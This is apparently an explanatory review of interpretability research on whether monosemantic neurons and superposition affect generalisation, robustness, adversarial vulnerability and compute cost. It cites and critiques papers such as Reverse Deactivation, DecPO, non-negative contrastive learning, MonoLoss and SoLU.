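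Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest value of $\alpha$ tested. In ResNet18, accuracy fell to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$. ResNet20 deteriorated faster, and many of its units stopped responding to any input. To test whether these dead units explained the decline, Leavitt and Morcos switched to an activation function that prevents them, but most of the loss in accuracy remained.

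This experiment is stronger causal evidence than the comparison with batch normalisation. The researchers keep the architecture and data the same and choose how strongly to discourage selectivity, so selective units can't simply be a by-product of some other difference between good and bad networks. But the extra term can also change other properties of the representation. Many penalties reduce overfitting, and a comparison with an unrelated penalty would show how much of ResNet18's two-point gain came from lower selectivity. Test accuracy also depends on how well a network fits its training data, so the decline at positive $\alpha$ may not be a failure to generalise.

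The penalty might also have rotated class-selective directions away from individual units instead of removing them. Leavitt and Morcos tested for this with canonical correlation analysis, which compares two sets of activations while ignoring rotations. In almost every setting, low-selectivity networks differed more from ordinary networks than from one another, so rotation alone could not explain the change. The researchers then searched each layer for the directions with the highest class selectivity. On average, these also became less selective as the penalty grew, but in the last two convolutional layers they stayed about as selective as before.

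### Whether class selectivity measures single features

*Selectivity considered harmful* is about units that respond to a single class. A class is what the network has to predict, whereas most features in a classifier are shared by several classes. For example, an early unit that detects vertical edges may be monosemantic and still respond to every class in the dataset.

CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. Suppose a unit detects animals, with an average activation of 1 on each animal class and 0 on each vehicle class. Five of the nine classes other than its strongest also activate it, so its index is

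$$\frac{1 - 5/9}{1 + 5/9} \approx 0.29$$

Now suppose a second unit responds equally to cats and cars and to nothing else. Only one of the other nine classes activates it, and its index is

$$\frac{1 - 1/9}{1 + 1/9} = 0.80$$

The polysemantic unit scores far higher on the index than the single-feature one, so rewarding a high index could remove useful single-feature units such as the animal detector. The resulting loss of accuracy would be weak evidence about whether monosemanticity is harmful.

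Results for different layers are consistent with this. Leavitt and Morcos improved ResNet18's accuracy by penalising selectivity in only the first three layers, where useful features are least likely to coincide with classes. Penalising it in the last three layers instead raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point at most, and lowered ResNet20's. But rewarding selectivity in the last three layers also lowered accuracy in both networks, so distance from the output can't be the whole explanation.

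Selectivity for features simpler than a class can instead be associated with better performance. Leavitt and Morcos cite an experiment by Jumpei Ukita (2018) on units that respond to edges at a particular angle. Networks with more orientation selectivity generalised better, and removing the most orientation-selective units harmed performance more than removing the least selective.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests, based on Leavitt and Morcos's results, that class selectivity may mislead researchers trying to understand networks. This is a reasonable warning about the class selectivity index, but it does not establish that a network would generalise worse if each unit represented one feature of whatever kind the task required.

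### The Monosemantic Scale

Wang, Di and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Learning from Emergence* that large models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. They started from earlier evidence that these neurons are rarer in larger models, and from their own finding that disabling a neuron for French does less damage in larger models. They compared a small network to a pupil who memorises answers, and a large one to an adult who can work them out. If the comparison is right, discouraging monosemantic neurons should help a network of any size.

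They needed a way to find such neurons during training without a list of features. Their Monosemantic Scale compares a neuron's latest activation $z$ with its own history:

$$\phi(z) = \frac{(z - \bar{z})^2}{S^2}$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the mean of its past activations and $S^2$ is their variance. A high score means that the neuron is unusually far from its average. The reasoning is that a monosemantic neuron is quiet most of the time and responds strongly when its one feature appears. The calculation is cheap because training only has to update a running mean and variance for each neuron.

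A rare, strong response does not show that a neuron has only one feature, though. If a neuron has an activation of 10 on a fraction $p$ of inputs and 0 on the rest, its mean is $10p$ and its variance is $100p(1-p)$. Its score when it fires is then

$$\phi = \frac{(10 - 10p)^2}{100\,p(1-p)} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

The Monosemantic Scale scores a neuron only by how rarely it fires. A neuron that responds to five unrelated features, each present in 0.2% of inputs, fires 1% of the time and scores 99. A perfectly monosemantic neuron for French scores 4 in a dataset where a fifth of the text is French. Suppressing high-scoring neurons may therefore suppress polysemantic ones.

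### Reverse Deactivation

Wang and colleagues noticed that trying to discourage a neuron's unusually high activations by replacing them with typical ones during training does not make the neuron less responsive, and can make it more so. Suppose a neuron normally has an activation of about 1 but reaches 7 when the input is a picture of a cat. Replacing the 7 with 1 forces later layers to get information about the cat from other neurons, but does not reduce the neuron's own response to the cat.

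If the replacement is the constant 1, the error signal that adjusts the weights can't pass back through it, so the earlier layers don't change how this neuron responds. Subtracting a constant 6 from the neuron's activation of 7 also gives 1, but it lets the signal through. The network did better when later layers received a 7, so training pushes the 1 up, say to 2. Since the 6 is fixed, the neuron's own activation has to rise from 7 to 8.

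Reverse Deactivation flips the neuron's sign before adding a constant:

$$z' = -z + (\bar{z} + z)_{\text{constant}}$$

In the example, the output is $-7 + 8 = 1$. Training again pushes the output towards 2, but because the 8 is fixed, the neuron's activation must now fall from 7 to 6. Wang and colleagues proved that the method reduces the activation if the learning rate is small enough and the loss grows as the neuron's output moves away from its original value. The procedure applies only during training.

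They tested it on language, image and physics tasks. For language, they used BERT on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. For images, they used three sizes of Swin-Transformer on ImageNet. The physics task was to forecast rainfall from radar images of Hong Kong. The basic version modified only the highest-scoring neuron, while the tuned version searched for the best number of neurons to modify and the best strength of the effect. The table compares both with the method that subtracts a constant.

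| Model and measure | Original | Subtracting a constant | Reverse Deactivation | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, average GLUE score | 79.6 | 79.8 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| Swin-T, accuracy (%) | 80.9 | 81.0 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| Swin-S, accuracy (%) | 83.2 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 83.5 |
| Swin-B, accuracy (%) | 85.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 85.2 |
| Rainfall model, weighted squared error (lower is better) | 309.96 | 310.13 | 309.94 | 298.16 |

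Most of these gains are small. The largest, a 3.8% reduction in the rainfall model's squared error, appeared only after tuning, and the model's absolute error fell by less than 0.5%. Two of the GLUE tasks account for nearly two thirds of the tuned version's gain in language. Wang and colleagues also took the original BERT's scores from the paper that introduced it, so some of the difference could come from retraining.

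For the tuned version, they reported p-values of 0.02 for language, 0.07 for images and 0.06 for rainfall. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the method had no effect. They accepted p-values below 0.1, but only the language result is below the more common threshold of 0.05. The tuned version was also the best of 25 combinations of settings, which makes it more likely that a favourable result arose by chance.

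The constant-subtraction results fit the hypothesis poorly. On Swin-B, Wang and colleagues measured how one training update changed the Monosemantic Scale of the affected neurons. Reverse Deactivation lowered it by 0.013% on average, compared with 0.003% in ordinary training, while subtracting a constant raised it by 0.044%. Yet subtracting a constant improved BERT slightly and matched the basic version of Reverse Deactivation on Swin-S. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training later layers not to depend on any one neuron. Dropout, a much older technique that switches off random units during training, has a similar purpose.

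All the language and image experiments started with models that had already finished their main training. Wang and colleagues expected larger gains from using the method throughout training, but were able to test this only on the rainfall model. After the same final stage of training, the rainfall model that had used Reverse Deactivation in its main training had a squared error 1.29% lower than the one that had not. This result is encouraging for the method, but it is little evidence about large language models, which motivated the hypothesis.

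### The reply from feature decorrelation

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argued for the opposite policy in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* They first re-examined the claim that larger models are less monosemantic, using a measure from Gurnee and colleagues that multiplies a neuron's bias by the size of its incoming weights. In a simple theoretical case, this product falls as more features share the same two dimensions.

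The trend was inconsistent. Among the Pythia models, the one with 410 million parameters scored as more monosemantic than the one with 6.9 billion, as Wang and colleagues would expect. But the 1-billion-parameter model scored as less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion one, and the two largest GPT-2 models scored as more monosemantic than GPT-2 medium. Yan and colleagues concluded that there is no clear relationship between monosemanticity and model size, and that differences in training make comparisons between models unreliable. This weakens the motivation for Reverse Deactivation but does not test the method.

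Yan and colleagues then studied how a single model changes during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. The Llama models they studied have no biases, so they used a different measure, feature decorrelation, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the activations for different inputs. It is high when those activations point in different directions. DPO raised feature decorrelation in Llama 2, and they took this as evidence that monosemanticity accompanies better performance.

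They next added a penalty for correlated activations to DPO to make DecPO. For comparison, they combined DPO with an L1 penalty, which directly encourages sparse activations. They used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to judge whether each response met its dataset's criteria. The three datasets covered toxic language, helping people reframe negative thoughts, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. Higher scores are better.

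| Model and dataset | DPO | DPO with L1 penalty | DecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base, toxicity | 44.0 | 50.0 | 56.0 |
| Llama 2 7B base, reframing | 45.6 | 47.8 | 53.3 |
| Llama 2 7B base, sycophancy | 11.1 | 13.3 | 22.2 |
| Llama 2 7B chat, toxicity | 30.0 | 28.0 | 43.0 |
| Llama 2 7B chat, reframing | 69.5 | 62.8 | 75.8 |
| Llama 2 7B chat, sycophancy | 68.0 | 67.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, toxicity | 56.0 | 58.0 | 57.0 |
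| Llama 3 8B Instruct, reframing | 78.3 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, sycophancy | 13.3 | 11.1 | 17.8 |

DecPO beat ordinary DPO in all nine comparisons, often by a wide margin. The results depended heavily on which layer received the penalty, and the best layer differed between datasets.

It is much less clear whether monosemanticity caused the improvement. Yan and colleagues justify their measure by noting that features with separate neurons have perpendicular directions, but features that share neurons can also be perpendicular, as in the earlier example of two features rotated by 45 degrees. Rotating a layer's activations leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, so this measure can't be used to determine whether features line up with neurons.

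The L1 results also suggest that the gains did not come from having fewer active neurons. If they had, an L1 penalty, which encourages sparsity directly, should have helped too, but it lowered all three scores for the Llama 2 chat model. Yan and colleagues' own explanation does not require monosemantic neurons. They suggest that DPO tends to overfit when there are few preference examples, and that decorrelation helps by pushing the model to use a wider variety of features.

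## The case that single-feature representations generalise better

The main case for single-feature units is similar to Yan and colleagues' suggestion that decorrelation helped their models by reducing overfitting. *Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that single-feature units made little difference to accuracy on clean data, but argued that they help when labels are wrong, images are noisy or training examples are scarce.

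### Two ways to make units more selective

The baseline was contrastive learning, which trains a network on unlabelled images. The network receives two altered copies of an image, such as two different crops, and learns to give them similar outputs while giving other images different ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 this way on ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs.

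Their first method for obtaining monosemantic features was non-negative contrastive learning (NCL), which some of the same researchers had introduced in 2024. It applies a ReLU to the network's outputs, so that $f_+(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(f(x))$, and otherwise keeps the usual loss:

$$L_{\text{NCL}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\frac{\exp\big(f_+(x)^\top f_+(x^+)\big)}{\exp\big(f_+(x)^\top f_+(x^+)\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\exp\big(f_+(x)^\top f_+(x_i^-)\big)}$$

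Here $x$ and $x^+$ are two copies of one image, and the $x_i^-$ are $M$ other images. The loss depends only on dot products between outputs. Without the ReLU, rotating all the outputs together would not change the loss, so features would not be tied to particular units. The ReLU rules out most rotations because they would make some outputs negative. It also prevents the dot product of the outputs for two unlike images from falling below zero, and the product reaches zero only if no unit is active on both images. In an idealised case where every image belongs to a hidden class and $x$ and $x^+$ always share a class, giving each class its own unit minimises the loss.

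The second method was a TopK sparse autoencoder trained on the outputs of the frozen ordinary network. It had 2,048 latents, the same as the number of outputs, and kept the 256 largest latent activations.

The team measured a unit's monosemanticity as the share of the images activating it that belong to the most common class among them. On ImageNet-100, the average score was 1.0 for the ordinary network, 7.2 for the SAE and 12.3 for NCL. These scores appear to be percentages. With 100 equally common classes, a unit that is active on every image scores 1%, so the ordinary network's score may only mean that its units are rarely exactly zero. NCL units are more selective, but on average about 88% of the images that activate one come from outside its most common class. Such a unit could represent a single feature that many classes share, such as wheels, or it could be polysemantic.

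### Wrong labels and unfamiliar images

Zhang and colleagues then trained a linear probe on each set of frozen features. In some runs they replaced a fraction of the training labels with random wrong ones. In others they trained on clean data and tested on altered images. The table gives the probes' accuracy on ImageNet-100 in per cent.

| Condition | Ordinary features | NCL | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
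| Clean | 66.8 | 66.7 | 66.2 |
| 30% of training labels wrong | 60.1 | 63.8 | 60.7 |
| 60% of training labels wrong | 54.9 | 60.8 | 58.6 |
| 90% of training labels wrong | 34.4 | 48.1 | 45.9 |
| Strong Gaussian noise in test images | 28.7 | 33.3 | 30.6 |
| Sketches | 23.5 | 25.2 | 24.4 |
| Images in the style of artworks | 16.5 | 18.7 | 17.2 |
| Corrupted images | 31.7 | 33.6 | 32.5 |

A classifier can still learn the right class when 90% of the labels are wrong, because the errors are spread evenly over the other 99 classes. The right label appears on 10% of a class's images and each wrong one on about 0.9%. The classifier has to ignore these scattered errors, and it does badly if it fits them individually. The CIFAR-100 results followed the same pattern, except that NCL lost 1.8 points on clean labels. With 90% of the labels wrong, it gained 9.6 points.

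The label-noise results are the most impressive, but they come from ordinary test images, with only the training labels corrupted. On out-of-distribution images such as sketches, artworks and corrupted images, NCL gained about two points and the SAE less than one. These gains are consistent, but all the methods still lost about half of their clean accuracy or more.

### Fine-tuning with little data

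A linear probe does not change the network's weights. To see what happens when they do change, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the ordinary pretrained network on labelled images, with and without a ReLU on the features that enter the final classifier. The ReLU version had much higher class consistency.

| Share of ImageNet-100 used | Training accuracy, ordinary | Training accuracy, with ReLU | Validation accuracy, ordinary | Validation accuracy, with ReLU |
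|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.5 | 83.6 | 49.2 | 52.9 |
| 20% | 89.7 | 86.3 | 60.8 | 62.8 |
| 50% | 89.7 | 88.5 | 72.2 | 73.9 |
| 100% | 90.5 | 89.2 | 75.6 | 76.1 |

The networks with the ReLU fitted their training images less well and new images better, a sign of reduced overfitting. The benefit was largest with the least data and almost disappeared with the full dataset. When most of the labels were wrong, the gap in validation accuracy grew to more than ten points.

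For language models, the team developed MonoLoRA, a sparse version of LoRA, which is a common fine-tuning method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. They applied both methods to Llama-2-7b-chat because it had already been trained to refuse harmful requests, and further fine-tuning can make such a model less likely to refuse. They fine-tuned it on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative, and Dolly, a dataset of instructions with answers. A separate model, ShieldGemma, then scored how harmful the fine-tuned model's responses were.

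| Model | Harm score after SST-2 (lower is better) | SST-2 accuracy | Harm score after Dolly (lower is better) | Dolly score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.83 | 88.65 | 4.83 | 10.21 |
| LoRA | 7.90 | 92.78 | 6.12 | 14.08 |
| MonoLoRA | 3.53 | 94.84 | 6.04 | 14.48 |

MonoLoRA did much better on SST-2, but the two methods were nearly equal on Dolly. With a second safety model, the differences were only 0.6 points on SST-2 and 1.2 on Dolly, both in MonoLoRA's favour. Neither method changed the average score of 0.47 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Zhang and colleagues here used the share of zero activations as a stand-in for monosemanticity, although sparse activations can be polysemantic.

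### The explanation from a toy model

According to Zhang and colleagues, monosemantic features are better separated, so a classifier that relies on them is less likely to fit noise. They tested this in Elhage and colleagues' toy model, with 40 features and 20 dimensions. The classifier had to identify the feature with the highest value. Without superposition, the network represented only 20 of the features and the classifier was right 50% of the time, which is close to the maximum because the answer is one of the missing features half the time. With superposition, it was right 58% of the time. When noise was added, the version without superposition did better, scoring 31% against 26% with 90% wrong labels, and 19% against 16% with noisy inputs.

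Each feature in this experiment was present 80% of the time. In the earlier two-feature calculation, sharing a dimension doubled the error at that frequency. Superposition is a poor way to store such common features, so the result may not apply to rare ones.

The team also offered a proof for two features and one dimension. The label is 1 if $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$ and 0 otherwise. The monosemantic code stores $x_1$, and the polysemantic code stores $x_1 - x_2$. For each code, they calculated

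$$J = \frac{|\mu_1 - \mu_0|}{\sigma_0\,\sigma_1}$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the code's averages for the two labels and $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are its standard deviations. With clean labels, $J$ is 10.2 for the polysemantic code and 6.2 for the monosemantic one. Wrong labels mix the two groups. This moves the averages closer together by the same proportion for both codes, but it adds more spread to the polysemantic code, whose groups started further apart. Once more than a quarter of the labels are wrong, the monosemantic code has the higher $J$.

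The proof does not establish that the monosemantic code is easier to classify, because $J$ depends on the scale of the code. Doubling every value halves $J$ but doesn't change how well a linear classifier can separate the groups. Squaring the numerator removes the dependence on scale, and the polysemantic code then scores higher at every noise rate below one half. The polysemantic code also determines the correct label, since $x_1 - x_2$ is positive exactly when the label is 1, and random errors in fewer than half the labels don't move that threshold. The monosemantic code has no information about $x_2$. The team's proof for noisy inputs uses the same measure and has the same problem, so the simulation with 40 features better supports their explanation.

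They also found a correlation between class consistency and correct classification in the real networks. After training with 90% wrong labels, the most active unit had a class consistency of 22.5 on correctly classified ImageNet-100 images and 16.3 on misclassified ones. Their explanation predicts this, but some classes may look more distinctive than others, which would make them easier both for a unit to pick out and for a classifier to recognise.

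### Monosemanticity or regularisation

Regularisation is anything that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. A sparse code might have this effect even if its latents were polysemantic. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of active latents in the SAE, which gives some indication of how much sparsity matters.

| Active latents, out of 2,048 | Clean labels | 30% wrong | 60% wrong | 90% wrong |
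|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2 | 59.3 | 58.3 | 45.9 |
| 256 | 66.1 | 60.6 | 58.6 | 45.7 |
| 512 | 66.4 | 60.4 | 55.7 | 43.1 |
| 1,024 | 66.8 | 60.4 | 55.2 | 38.9 |
| No SAE | 66.8 | 60.1 | 54.9 | 34.5 |

With 64 active latents, the probe did worse than with no SAE on clean labels and at 30% label noise, but far better at 90%. A strong regulariser would produce the same pattern. The latents may also have become more monosemantic as fewer were active, but the team did not report consistency scores for each setting. A useful control would be a code with the same number of active latents, but with directions that are random mixtures of features. If this code protected equally well against label noise, monosemanticity would not be the cause.

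The results for different layers point to another cause. In contrastive learning, a small network called the projector processes the main network's outputs during training. NCL applies its ReLU after the projector, so Zhang and colleagues tested the features there. Before the projector, with 90% of the labels wrong, ordinary features scored 9.7% and NCL features 9.8%. They took this lack of benefit as support for their view, since NCL doesn't force features to be monosemantic before the projector.

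But the ordinary network's accuracy also rose, from 9.7% before the projector to 34.4% after it, without any constraint to make its units monosemantic. This 24.7-point gain is much larger than the further 13.7 points from NCL, so some other property of the features must have a large effect on robustness to wrong labels. Perhaps the projector discards details that a classifier could use to memorise individual images. It does discard something useful, because accuracy on clean labels was higher before it, at 68.6% for the ordinary network and 69.5% for NCL.

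The paper compares monosemantic features with only one established remedy for wrong labels, a loss function called symmetric cross-entropy. With 95% of the labels wrong, both helped, and combining them helped more. The paper doesn't compare them with simpler regularisers, such as stronger weight decay on the probe or stopping its training early. With ordinary features, either might recover much of the lost accuracy.

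The experiments also do not show whether the width of the SAE matters. Its code was always 2,048 wide, the same as the layer it described, whereas interpretability researchers usually use several times as many latents as dimensions. A wider code could separate more features, but it would also give the probe more weights to fit errors with. A ResNet-18 with 100 classes also differs greatly from a large language model. Probes on SAE latents would be the closest equivalent in language models, but the team's only language experiments used MonoLoRA.

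### Rewarding monosemanticity directly

Both NCL and SAEs encourage monosemanticity indirectly. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, instead added a monosemanticity score to the training loss. The score, MonoScore, comes from earlier work by Pach and colleagues (2025). For one unit, it is

$$MS = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}$$

where $a_n$ is the unit's activation on image $n$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of images $n$ and $m$ according to a separate, frozen image model. A unit scores highly if the images that activate it strongly resemble one another. Unlike the class selectivity index, the score does not need class labels.

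Comparing every pair of images is too slow for training. If $h_n$ is the frozen model's description of image $n$, scaled to length one, the numerator can be rewritten as

$$\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big\|\textstyle\sum_n a_n h_n\big\|^2 - \sum_n a_n^2\Big)$$

because expanding the square counts every pair twice and every image once with itself. One pass through the images is then enough. For 65,536 images, this cut the calculation from 25 minutes to 1.2 seconds.

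Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained image models, ResNet-50 and a version of CLIP, with the loss

$$L = \text{cross-entropy} + \lambda\,(1 - \overline{MS})$$

where $\overline{MS}$ is the average score of the active units. When they applied it to the models' existing last layer, the models overfitted to a fixed subset of images that kept the score high. They therefore added a new linear layer before the classifier and applied the score there. The table compares accuracy without the extra term to the lowest and highest results from four values of $\lambda$.

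| Model and dataset | Without MonoLoss | Lowest with MonoLoss | Highest with MonoLoss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 80.34 | 80.25 | 80.93 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 98.26 | 98.37 | 98.43 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 88.05 | 88.12 | 88.29 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 78.45 | 78.34 | 78.52 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 98.09 | 98.00 | 98.20 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 | 88.04 | 88.32 | 88.47 |

The researchers call the gains consistent, but seven of the 24 settings with MonoLoss did worse than the baseline. Most of the differences are a few tenths of a point or less, and the researchers report no error ranges. The best ResNet-50 result on ImageNet was a gain of 0.6 points at one value of $\lambda$, while the other three values gave slightly lower accuracy than the baseline.

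More interestingly, accuracy did not fall, whereas Leavitt and Morcos had found that even a small reward for class selectivity harmed their networks. One likely reason is that MonoLoss acted on a single new layer in a network that already had good features, so the earlier layers could stay much as they were. The accuracy tests used ordinary images, so they provide no evidence about noise or unfamiliar inputs.

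### Storing examples instead of features

If superposition makes memorisation easier, that could explain why features that are not in superposition withstand wrong labels better. Henighan, Carter and colleagues studied memorisation in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023) by training the toy model on a limited number of examples. Their network had two hidden dimensions and 10,000 features, each absent 99.9% of the time.

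With few training examples, the feature directions looked disordered, but the hidden activations for the examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network had stored the examples themselves in superposition. Examples are ideal for this because each training input is exactly one of them, so no two are ever active together and they can't interfere during training.

With many examples, the network instead stored five of the features in a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. This solution also works on new inputs. At intermediate dataset sizes, adding examples first raised the test loss and then lowered it, a pattern called double descent.

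Adam Jermyn repeated the experiment and found the same three stages, but starting at different dataset sizes. The network switched to storing features once each had appeared about ten times in the training data, and changing the weight decay did not move this point. When he repeated one training example five times in a dataset of 30,000, the network stored that example and four features, instead of five features. A network can therefore memorise some examples while learning general features.

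The memorising and generalising networks both use superposition. They differ in whether they store examples or features, which can't be determined by counting how many things a layer represents per dimension. Preventing superposition would make it harder for this network to memorise examples, as Zhang and colleagues' explanation requires, but with plenty of data it would also leave the network room for only two of the five features.

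### Interference and adversarial examples

The evidence that superposition itself does harm is clearer for adversarial examples, the deliberately misleading inputs to which Elhage and colleagues' toy networks became more vulnerable as superposition formed. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out how such attacks succeed. If feature $i$ has value $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, reading out feature $j$ from the hidden activations $h$ gives

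$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The sum is the interference. It is usually small, but an attacker can choose many small changes whose interference all pushes in the same direction.

Their toy task gives a network evidence for several classes and asks which class has the most. If every class had its own perpendicular direction, changing the answer from $j$ to $k$ would require giving $k$ more evidence than $j$, which would make $k$ the correct answer. When the directions overlap, evidence for unrelated classes also affects the comparison. The most efficient attack changes the evidence for class $i$ in proportion to

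$$v_i^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

where $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions the network uses to read out the two classes. Attacks that the researchers found by a standard search matched this prediction closely, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. That is less surprising than it sounds, because the network is linear and the search follows its gradient. A more informative result is that attacks on one network worked on another only 5% of the time when their feature arrangements differed, but 98% of the time when the arrangements were alike.

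The team inserted a narrow layer before the final classification in vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, and found the same structure in attacks on them. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the connection between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, they increased superposition by making features rarer, and vulnerability rose, apart from a dip when features settled into opposite pairs. Making features rarer also changes the data, so this comparison is imperfect. They then kept the data the same and trained half the networks on adversarial examples as well as clean ones. The adversarially trained networks represented fewer features,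 and in the pair of networks examined closely, the adversarially trained one had about half as much interference on average.

In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody has a way to adjust superposition there. They fitted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to ResNet-18 models that other researchers had trained to resist adversarial attacks of different strengths. With the same number of active latents, the SAEs reconstructed the more robust models' activations better. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But the activations of robust networks might instead vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct however much the features overlap.

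These findings concern overlapping directions, not polysemantic units. Rotating perpendicular features into line with the units would remove polysemanticity but none of this vulnerability. Removing overlap, however, has a drawback when width is fixed. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs, and Gorton and Lewis suggest that this happens because a network with less superposition has less capacity.

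## The case that the cost is width and compute: networks with few active neurons

Gorton and Lewis assume a fixed width when they explain the lower accuracy, but a designer can change the width. Some interpretability researchers hold that a network with few active neurons can match a dense one if it is wider or trains for longer. On this view, interpretable neurons require more computation but do not limit what the network can learn. Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks fit this view, since single-feature neurons did not raise the loss once neurons outnumbered features. For networks trained on real text, it matters how much extra width or computation is needed and whether that amount grows with the size of the network. The view would be wrong if a sparse network's loss levelled off above a dense network's, however wide the sparse network was or however long it trained.

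The networks in this section are transformers, the standard design for language models. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately and contains the neurons. Most of the methods here change the MLP or its input and leave attention unchanged.

### SoLU

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

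$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The fraction is the softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one and gives most of the total to the largest entries. Strong neurons therefore suppress weak ones. For the input (4, 1, 4, 1), the output is roughly (2, 0, 2, 0).

SoLU also weakens any feature that is spread over several neurons. For example, the vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. Here, a feature with its own neuron keeps about 95% of its strength, while one spread evenly over four neurons keeps 25%.

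On its own, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Matching an ordinary model's performance would therefore take a SoLU model about 1.4 to 2 times as large. The performance loss was greater in larger models, so this factor might keep growing with size. The largest language models already cost millions of dollars to train, and Elhage and colleagues thought it would be hard to persuade companies to spend millions more for the same performance.

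They found that adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU removed the penalty and required less compute than the earlier remedy. LayerNorm is a common operation that subtracts the average from a list of activations and divides the result by its standard deviation. The team trained models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters, and each performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. Most differences in loss were within 0.01, on losses between 1.6 and 3. Seven standard tests showed no systematic difference, although SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

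Members of the team measured interpretability by spending one or two minutes per neuron looking at passages that activated it strongly, without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. The team examined 60 neurons per model, so this smaller increase is about five neurons and could be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the neurons of a larger model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise in two minutes.

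### How LayerNorm can let superposition back in

Elhage and colleagues came to suspect that LayerNorm had restored performance by restoring superposition. If every activation shrinks by the same factor, their standard deviation does too, so LayerNorm's output stays the same. When no feature with its own neuron is active, LayerNorm can therefore scale back up the features that SoLU has suppressed.

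The denominator of the softmax is the same for every neuron in the list, so LayerNorm cancels it:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}\big(x \cdot e^{x}\big)$$

Dividing by the sum therefore changes the pre-LayerNorm activations that researchers inspect, but not what the rest of the network receives. Some pressure towards single neurons remains because $x \cdot e^{x}$ still exaggerates the difference between large and small activations.

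The team looked for signs of hidden features by comparing activations before and after the LayerNorm. For one neuron that appeared to respond to the words "left" and "right", a team member sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, examples that did not fit were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. This was an informal check of one neuron, and he knew whether each example came from before or after the LayerNorm. The team had the same impression from looking at many other neurons.

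SoLU models with LayerNorm are poor evidence that a network can have single-feature neurons without losing performance, because they probably still relied on superposition in small activations, where researchers were less likely to notice it. The 30–50% penalty without LayerNorm is a better estimate of how much SoLU itself hurts performance, though even that version may still use some superposition.

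Elhage and colleagues' measure of interpretability uses only the examples that activate a neuron most strongly. They had hoped that these would predict the neuron's behaviour at lower activations, but in a note added after publication they said that further experiments had made them doubt this, especially for models designed to have clean strong activations.

In an independent test reported in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on records of chess games, which let them compare neurons with facts about the board. For each fact, they found the neuron that detected it best, and then averaged these neurons' F1 scores. The SoLU model scored 0.306 and a model with plain ReLU neurons scored 0.312, both below the 0.356 of an ordinary model. A sparser activation function therefore did not help by itself on this measure.

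### Keeping only the strongest neurons

SoLU only discourages weak activations. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, removed them entirely by applying TopK, the rule that many sparse autoencoders use, to the neurons of the language model itself:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}} \cdot \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big)$$

Each row of $V_{\text{in}}$ determines what one neuron responds to, and the matching column of $V_{\text{out}}$ is the vector that neuron adds to the output. The output is therefore a sum of at most $K$ known vectors.

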